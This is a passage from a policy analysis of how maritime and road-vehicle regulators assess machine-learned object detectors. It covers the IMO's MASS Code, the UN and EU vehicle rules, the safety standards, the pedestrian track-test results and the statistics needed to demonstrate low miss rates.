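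DNV also offers a family of class notations, which are labels that record what a ship's design has been assessed for. They combine the guideline's risk assessment with functional requirements and classify a system in three ways:

- by function: navigation, engineering, operations or safety;
- by degree of autonomy: remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy;
- by where control takes place: on board, off the ship or both.

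A camera system that advises an officer on the bridge would fall under navigation, decision support and onboard control. These labels describe the system's role but don't measure its reliability. DNV describes the approach as deliberately flexible. Flexibility suits a changing technology, but it makes approvals hard to compare unless applicants publish their test conditions and results.

In *SIMAROS*, a project on safe autonomous ferry crossings, DNV's task is to develop a way to assure the first system, which provides decision support for navigation. DNV argues that the current framework for ship safety cannot handle systems this complex and that the industry needs new tools for testing them. DNV would probably sell such testing services, but the many questions the MASS Code leaves open support its argument.

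The American classification society ABS expects people to remain involved in operating ships. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), ABS's vice president for technology, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. The article gives his view of the industry and does not set test requirements. Supervision can lower the reliability a detector needs, but only if the supervisor is likely to notice what the detector misses.

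### What a trial at sea can measure

Japan's MEGURI 2040 project is one of the larger trial programmes. Its second stage used four vessels and two remote operations centres to prepare the technology, rules and working methods for commercial autonomous ships. IMO's summary of Japan's submission contains no detection results, so it does not show how well any lookout system performed.

A programme of that size could collect useful statistics. If each of four ships had five relevant encounters a day, all independent and checked for missed vessels, it would take five months to collect the 2,995 encounters needed for a claim of 1 in 1,000. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about four years.

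Most of those encounters would be easy, however. If only 1 in 50 involved a small boat close ahead, where a camera lookout matters most, the four ships would need about 20 years to collect 2,995 such encounters. Staged approaches with small boats could shorten that time, but the boats' crews would avoid the rough weather and heavy traffic that make real encounters dangerous.

Small boats are also hard to see at a useful distance. Suppose a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 4,000 pixels. At one nautical mile, each pixel covers about half a metre. A five-metre kayak seen from the side is ten pixels long, and its paddler rises about two pixels above the water. Seen from the front, the kayak is only one or two pixels wide. A 100-metre ship seen from the side is still 34 pixels long at six nautical miles. A detector can therefore score well on a test set made up mainly of ships without being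 tested on its hardest targets.

Waves can hide such a small object completely, and sun glare can remove the contrast between it and the water. Spray can blur every camera on the same mast at once. The MASS Code's risk assessment should cover events that affect several systems together, so an applicant cannot count two cameras exposed to the same spray as independent protection.

Public data are limited too. MVTD, the maritime tracking dataset described earlier, has only 182 videos. If those videos covered ten sea areas equally, each area would have about 18. Even if a detector made no serious errors in one area's videos, the upper confidence bound on the share of videos there with a serious error would be about 15 per cent. Fishing boats, ferries and buoys can look quite different from one area to another, so a score averaged over all the videos is weak evidence of performance on a particular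 route.

### Limits on what the system may do

The MASS Code restricts the conditions in which a system may operate and requires people to be able to take over. Unlike ED-324, the draft aviation standard, it does not exclude learned models from the most critical functions.

The code distinguishes the operational envelope, which describes what the whole ship can safely do, from the operational design domain of each system. Their limits can include visibility, wave height, daylight and traffic density. If glare blinds a camera, the camera system has left its domain, but the ship may still be within its envelope because radar and an officer can keep watch. If the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state, a preplanned condition that avoids harm to people and other ships.

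An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within its domain. An ordinary sensor can measure wave height or wind speed, but traffic is harder to measure. The code's example is a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles. If the system counts ships with its own detector, every missed ship lowers the count, and the system may keep operating after it has passed the limit. It needs another source for the count, such as radar.

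The written requirements for human control are strict. A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, but can work ashore if nobody is on board. Crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over, with ample time and enough information to understand the situation. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

The detector does not have to handle fog or uncertain detections itself if it can flag them to a remote operator, but this fails when it misses a boat and reports nothing unusual. If the operator then notices the boat half a nautical mile ahead, and the two vessels are closing at 15 knots, the operator has two minutes to understand the situation and change course. The code also permits one operator to be responsible for several ships, so the operator may be looking at a different one.

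An applicant who counts on human supervision in a safety case should therefore test how often operators notice objects that the detector has missed. The code involves remote operators in validation under realistic conditions, which helps a little, but it sets no success rate for them.

### After the ship enters service

The ship has to pass annual, intermediate and renewal surveys. It also needs an additional survey after a major change to its autonomous systems, including software updates that could affect compatibility, security or stability. Retraining a detector might affect none of these and still raise its miss rate for kayaks. The code does not list retraining as a major change, but the list is not exhaustive, so a flag state can treat it as one. It would help if applicants and flag states agreed in advance on which tests to repeat after retraining.

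Changing a ship's intended operation also reopens part of the risk assessment. Moving the ship to a new region would usually count as such a change, because its operational envelope includes the geographic area. The flag state can then ask for test recordings from the new route.

The code calls for electronic records that investigators can use to reconstruct the ship's operation, including automated decisions. The ship should keep these records for at least 30 days. At five relevant encounters a day, 30 days of records would cover 150 encounters. If people checked them all and found no misses, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate would still be 2 per cent. The code also does not expressly require the original camera images, which people would need for that check, as they would for aircraft.

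The IMO plans to use experience from service to write a mandatory version of the code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the mandatory code is expected to be adopted by 1 July 2030 at the latest and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Before then, an experience-building phase is meant to collect data from ships using the voluntary code. The working group that finalised the code ran out of time to discuss a framework for this phase, so the IMO's safety committee asked for proposals for its next session, in December 2026.

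Whether a learned lookout's miss rate can be measured in service depends largely on what the IMO asks operators to report. Accident reports alone would produce few cases and no miss rate. If 50 ships each recorded five relevant encounters a day, they would have enough data in four months to test a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, assuming the encounters were independent and missed vessels could be reliably identified. Japan and the industry group One Sea have both proposed standardised reporting, which could make such figures comparable between ships. Other delegations want to avoid an excessive burden on operators, and checking thousands of recordings would be expensive.

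## How does road-vehicle approval treat learned perception?

In the European Union, an authority has to approve the design of a car with a learned pedestrian detector before the manufacturer can sell the car. In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets federal standards, and the regulator can investigate later. Neither route sets a maximum miss rate for the detector.

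### Who approves the car?

Under European type approval, a national authority examines the manufacturer's documents and tests sample vehicles, usually through a technical service. Many of the requirements come from UN regulations. Countries that apply a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so one authority's judgement of a detector can allow vehicles that use it onto the roads of dozens of countries.

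US federal law has no equivalent approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No federal standard covers perception in automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operational domain. The closest is a 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, which prescribes track tests with pedestrian dummies. Balk (2026), in *G104 "Driver-Out" Readiness*, lists standards, exemptions and vehicle defects among the federal tools and says the states share oversight. California, for example, requires a permit to operate driverless cars.

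If evidence is missing, a European authority can withhold approval until the manufacturer provides it. In the US, a car that meets the existing standards can stay on sale unless the manufacturer or NHTSA identifies a safety defect, as happened with the Cruise and Waymo recalls. A detector that fails rarely could be in use for a long time before anyone has seen enough failures to identify the defect.

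### Which rules apply in autumn 2026?

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists, now up to 130 km/h | In force since January 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a fixed area, and automated valet parking | In force; amended in March 2026 |
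| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems in general, in cars, buses and lorries | UN forum voted for it in June 2026; not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorisation of self-driving vehicles and licensing of their operators | Law since May 2024; government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |

The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the 62 parties six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News (2026) reported that it would enter into force in roughly one month. According to the Council of the EU, the agenda of the same June session included amendments to Regulation 157.

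The forum also adopted identical rules under a 1998 agreement, which includes the US, Canada and China. That agreement does not provide for mutual recognition, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The vote did not change US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and gives written reasons if it decides it cannot.

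### A careful driver instead of a failure rate

Regulation 185 requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the UK Act uses almost the same phrase. Neither sets an allowable number of crashes or missed pedestrians per hour.

Proposed guidance for the UN rules would let manufacturers explain how they interpret this standard. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises the proposal on a separate page from its *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). According to that summary, a manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver or with a description of good driving behaviour, and neither would be presumed better.

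The choice can matter a great deal for perception. In a driver model published with Regulation 157, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. At ten frames a second, a system that otherwise responded instantly could miss the other car in 11 successive frames and still brake as early as that driver. A comparison based on crash statistics would need the large mileages that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

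Carmakers and consumer advocates both want verifiable standards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, is concerned about the human-driver requirement and asks for terms that authorities can assess and verify. In *CR Comments on NHTSA RFC Re UNECE ADS GTR* (2026), Consumer Reports wants regulators to judge the system as a driver, against demonstrable and enforceable standards.

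The EU regulation comes closest to a numerical target. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for the whole vehicle, but manufacturers may justify other measures. Supporting that rate with a zero-failure test would take 30 million hours without a death. EU rules allow up to 1,500 registrations a year for most types of fully automated vehicle. If a manufacturer registered 1,500 vehicles at the start of each year and each ran for ten hours a day, the fleet would take almost three years to reach 30 million hours, and the software could not change in any way that affected safety during that time.

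Regulation 157 sets a minimum range for perception itself. A system with a top speed of 60 km/h needs a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, which the technical service checks during the track tests. A car travelling at that speed stops in about 28 metres if it starts braking at 7 metres per second squared after half a second. The remaining 18 metres allow roughly one more second of missed detections. The regulation does not limit how often the detector may miss an object for longer than that.

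### Where do offline test results enter?

The new UN rules combine several kinds of evidence, and offline perception results can contribute to most of them.

| Evidence | What the authority looks at | What offline perception tests can add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management audit | How the company identifies hazards, assigns responsibility and controls changes | Records of how it selects data and decides whether a model passes |
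| Safety case | The argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | Support for claims about the detector in stated conditions |
| Simulation | Many scenarios, including dangerous ones | A check that simulated sensor data produce realistic errors |
| Track tests | A small number of staged situations | A choice of difficult situations to stage |
| Road tests | Behaviour in ordinary traffic | Scores on the recordings, once people have labelled them |
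| Monitoring in service | Crashes and other failures after approval | Measured miss rates, if the company labels a sample of encounters |

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft UN rules. Authorities would assess whether a simulation is credible, and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

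EU Regulation 2022/1426 likewise supplements its tests with the manufacturer's documents. The European Commission explains in the preamble that this is because automated driving systems are complex.

None of the rules in the earlier table specifies how many independent encounters a safety case needs to support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. One authority could therefore ask for far more evidence than another.

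This flexibility is sensible because manufacturers would soon train their models to pass a single required test set, and a fixed list of scenarios would suit some vehicles badly. But manufacturers can choose where in the EU to apply, much as shipowners can choose a flag, and the other countries generally have to accept the approval. Mutual recognition therefore works well only if authorities ask similar questions about the data.

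### What the standards ask

Manufacturers often build the safety case around four voluntary documents, three from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and one, UL 4600, from the US safety organisation UL.

| Document | What it asks about a learned detector | What it asks about the data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Could faulty hardware or software make it dangerous? | No specific method for judging a training or test set |
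| ISO 21448 | Could it cause harm even when nothing has broken? | Do the tests cover conditions known to trigger errors, and search for unknown ones? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Have engineers derived safety requirements for the learned part and shown that it meets them? | Have they specified, checked and maintained the datasets to suit those requirements? |
| UL 4600 | Does the safety case address the ways in which machine learning can fail? | Does it justify the data's coverage, quality and independence? |

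Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in a dark coat. ISO 26262 covers the failure if a broken connection blanked the camera, while ISO 21448 covers it if the camera worked but the model mistook the coat for shadow. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, would lead engineers to check whether their data requirements mentioned dark clothing at night. UL 4600 would require the safety case to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

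ISO 26262 gives failure rates as low as 1 in 100 million hours for the most critical functions, but these apply only to random hardware faults and don't limit how often a working detector may overlook someone. Under the other three documents, the developer has to set and justify its own targets.

Following a standard can make approval easier because the authority recognises the method. Proposed UN guidance, for example, lists Chinese standards on functional safety and on the safety of the intended function as references. But the authority still has to decide whether the evidence meets the law. A certificate of conformity to a standard does not allow anyone to sell a car in the EU, and a US manufacturer can certify a car without following UL 4600.

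### Pedestrian tests on a track

Almost every approval scheme includes track tests, so their repeatability matters. *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* (Hsu, 27th International Conference on the Enhanced Safety of Vehicles (ESV), 2023) reports tests of 11 vehicles from the 2020 model year with driver-assistance systems that warn of a pedestrian and brake if necessary. NHTSA supervised the tests.

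Each vehicle approached an adult-sized mannequin at 40 km/h. The mannequin walked across from the near side, ran across from the far side, stood facing away from the vehicle, or walked ahead of it in the same direction. Testers repeated each scenario by day, at night with low beams, and at night with high beams. They avoided rain, fog, glare, street lighting and nearby traffic. The results total 533 runs, with 4 to 12 for each combination of vehicle, lighting and whether the mannequin crossed.

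The table shows, for some of the vehicles, the number of runs with a warning. The first figure in each cell is for a crossing pedestrian and the second for one who was not crossing.

| Vehicle | Day | Night, low beams | Night, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 6; 6 of 6 | 0 of 7; 4 of 7 | 0 of 6; 5 of 6 |
| 5 | 10 of 10; 4 of 8 | 8 of 8; 0 of 4 | 10 of 10; 3 of 7 |
| 7 | 11 of 11; 1 of 5 | 11 of 11; 3 of 4 | 10 of 10; 11 of 11 |
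| 8 | 10 of 10; 8 of 8 | 0 of 5; 0 of 6 | 5 of 10; 0 of 7 |
| 9 | 11 of 11; 10 of 10 | 8 of 8; 6 of 6 | 10 of 10; 10 of 10 |
| All 11 | 96 of 104; 78 of 86 | 54 of 81; 48 of 71 | 79 of 96; 80 of 95 |

Vehicle 8 warned in all 18 daytime runs and in none of the 11 runs with low beams. Vehicle 7 reacted to a non-crossing pedestrian far more often at night with high beams than in daylight. These vehicles would look excellent or useless depending on which test conditions an authority chose.

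Some vehicles also responded differently when testers repeated the same scenario. By day, vehicle 5 warned in four of its eight runs with a pedestrian who was not crossing. Hsu gives an average warning time for both the standing and the walking mannequin, so the vehicle warned at least once in each scenario and must also have failed to warn in at least one of them.

Hsu tested whether each vehicle warned equally often for crossing and non-crossing pedestrians, and found a significant difference in 7 of 33 comparisons. One or two of these could have arisen by chance, but seven is too many to dismiss. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that a vehicle was reliable. Vehicle 8, for example, showed no difference with low beams because it never warned in any run.

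A vehicle can detect a pedestrian without giving a warning. Vehicle 4 never warned in 19 runs with a crossing pedestrian mannequin, but Hsu reports only warnings, so the vehicle may have detected the mannequin and braked without one. A warning can also come too late to help. With low beams, vehicle 11 warned of the mannequin crossing at walking pace an average of 0.18 seconds before the predicted collision. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels two metres in that time.

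Hsu also reviewed eight public collections of pedestrian images. Three included rain, none mentioned snow, fog or smoke, and none recorded whether a car had its high beams on. Gaps like these could explain poor results at night, but outsiders cannot check because the manufacturers' training data are not public.

### What can a handful of passes show?

After ten independent runs without a failure, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent. Vehicle 9 warned in all 55 of its runs, which gives a bound of 5.3 per cent even if those runs are treated as a representative sample. A car that fails to warn in one run out of five has a 51 per cent chance of passing three runs in a row and an 11 per cent chance of passing ten.

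The runs may not be independent either. They use the same track, mannequin and car, and often take place on the same evening. If the result depends mostly on the mannequin's clothing and the headlights, ten runs with the same clothing and headlights provide little more evidence than one.

A failure on the track is much more informative than a pass. If a detector missed only 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in the tested conditions, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of missing any in ten runs, so one miss is good reason to doubt a claim that the miss rate is that low. Track tests also check the whole vehicle. They can confirm that the brakes respond to the detector, that the installed version works, and that the simulator predicts the same result, though they cannot establish a low miss rate.

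The European Commission's new rules for valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), require the car to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. One test places an object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can add conditions, but the regulation does not set a number of repetitions.

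The object in this test is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A manufacturer whose detector cannot recognise a crawling toddler could specify a larger child, and the car would pass. The authority should therefore first ask whether anyone in the car park could be smaller than the specified size.

### Limits on what the system may do

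Unlike the draft aviation standard, road rules do not bar learned models from the most critical functions, but they do limit where or how fast the vehicle can drive. Regulation 157 restricts the type of road, and EU rules limit valet parking to 30 km/h. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared from that speed stops in about five metres, so a late detection is less likely to kill someone.

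The cap of 1,500 registrations a year limits how many people a faulty detector can endanger. The European Commission plans to lift it first for valet parking systems, because they are ready for large-scale production and UN steering and braking requirements now allow them to comply with the EU's ordinary type-approval rules.

A person has to supervise driver-assistance systems. UNECE, the UN body behind these regulations, accepts in Regulation 171 that such a system may not recognise some environmental conditions, and leaves responsibility with the driver. Supervision makes a low miss rate less urgent only if drivers keep watching, which the operator in the Uber collision did not do.

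Retraining is also restricted. A UN working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes each retrained model as a new version, which must be validated and assessed again before the manufacturer releases it under UN Regulation 156, the rule for software updates. Individual cars therefore don't learn on the road. It is harder to decide how much of the testing to repeat after retraining.

### Reporting after the car is on the road

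Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer to monitor its vehicles, equip them to record safety-relevant data and report failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on which driving failures manufacturers should report, including repeated or systematic departures from the performance requirements. A single event could also be reportable if it reveals an unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 adding an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet.

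In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA asked to reinstate this data collection with changes. Espeland uses the reports in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (2026) to describe crashes in which the automated system was engaged during the 30 seconds before the crash, and explicitly makes no safety claims.

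That caution is sensible because the order does not require companies to report their total mileage, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. The reports also leave out every pedestrian whom the detector missed but the car did not hit. None of the reporting duties described here expressly requires the labelled sample of ordinary encounters needed to measure a miss rate.

### Should the public be exposed while evidence accumulates?

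One argument for approving a vehicle and then monitoring it is that a test fleet of ordinary size cannot demonstrate a death rate as low as that of human drivers, so a regulator that required such proof would approve nothing. If the new cars are safer than human drivers, each year of delay leads to deaths that they would have prevented. Ordinary service also provides a sample of real operation, which a test set often lacks.

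The objection is that pedestrians and other drivers take part in this experiment without agreeing to it. At Kalra and Paddock's rates for 2013, a new car twice as deadly as human drivers would cause about six deaths over 275 million miles instead of three. Monitoring over that distance might not reveal the problem. If a regulator waited for seven deaths, the smallest number that would be surprising at the human rate, it would have only a 39 per cent chance of seeing that many.

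Injuries give an earlier signal. A car that also injured people at twice the human rate would injure about 15 over 10 million miles, compared with about eight for human drivers. A regulator that stepped in at 14 injuries would have a 67 per cent chance of stopping that car within those miles, and a less than 3 per cent chance of stopping one as safe as human drivers. Near misses and missed detections could reveal a problem sooner still, but only if the company looks for them and reports what it finds.

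Approval followed by monitoring is therefore reasonable when evidence gathered before sale shows that a large increase in risk is unlikely. The fleet should start small, and the authority should decide beforehand which results would stop it from growing. The EU's registration cap does part of this for now by limiting the fleet's size. The UN rules leave the details mostly to the safety case and the authority. The drafting group plans at least two more rounds of amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those amendments could require manufacturers to measure how often their detectors miss people in ordinary traffic.
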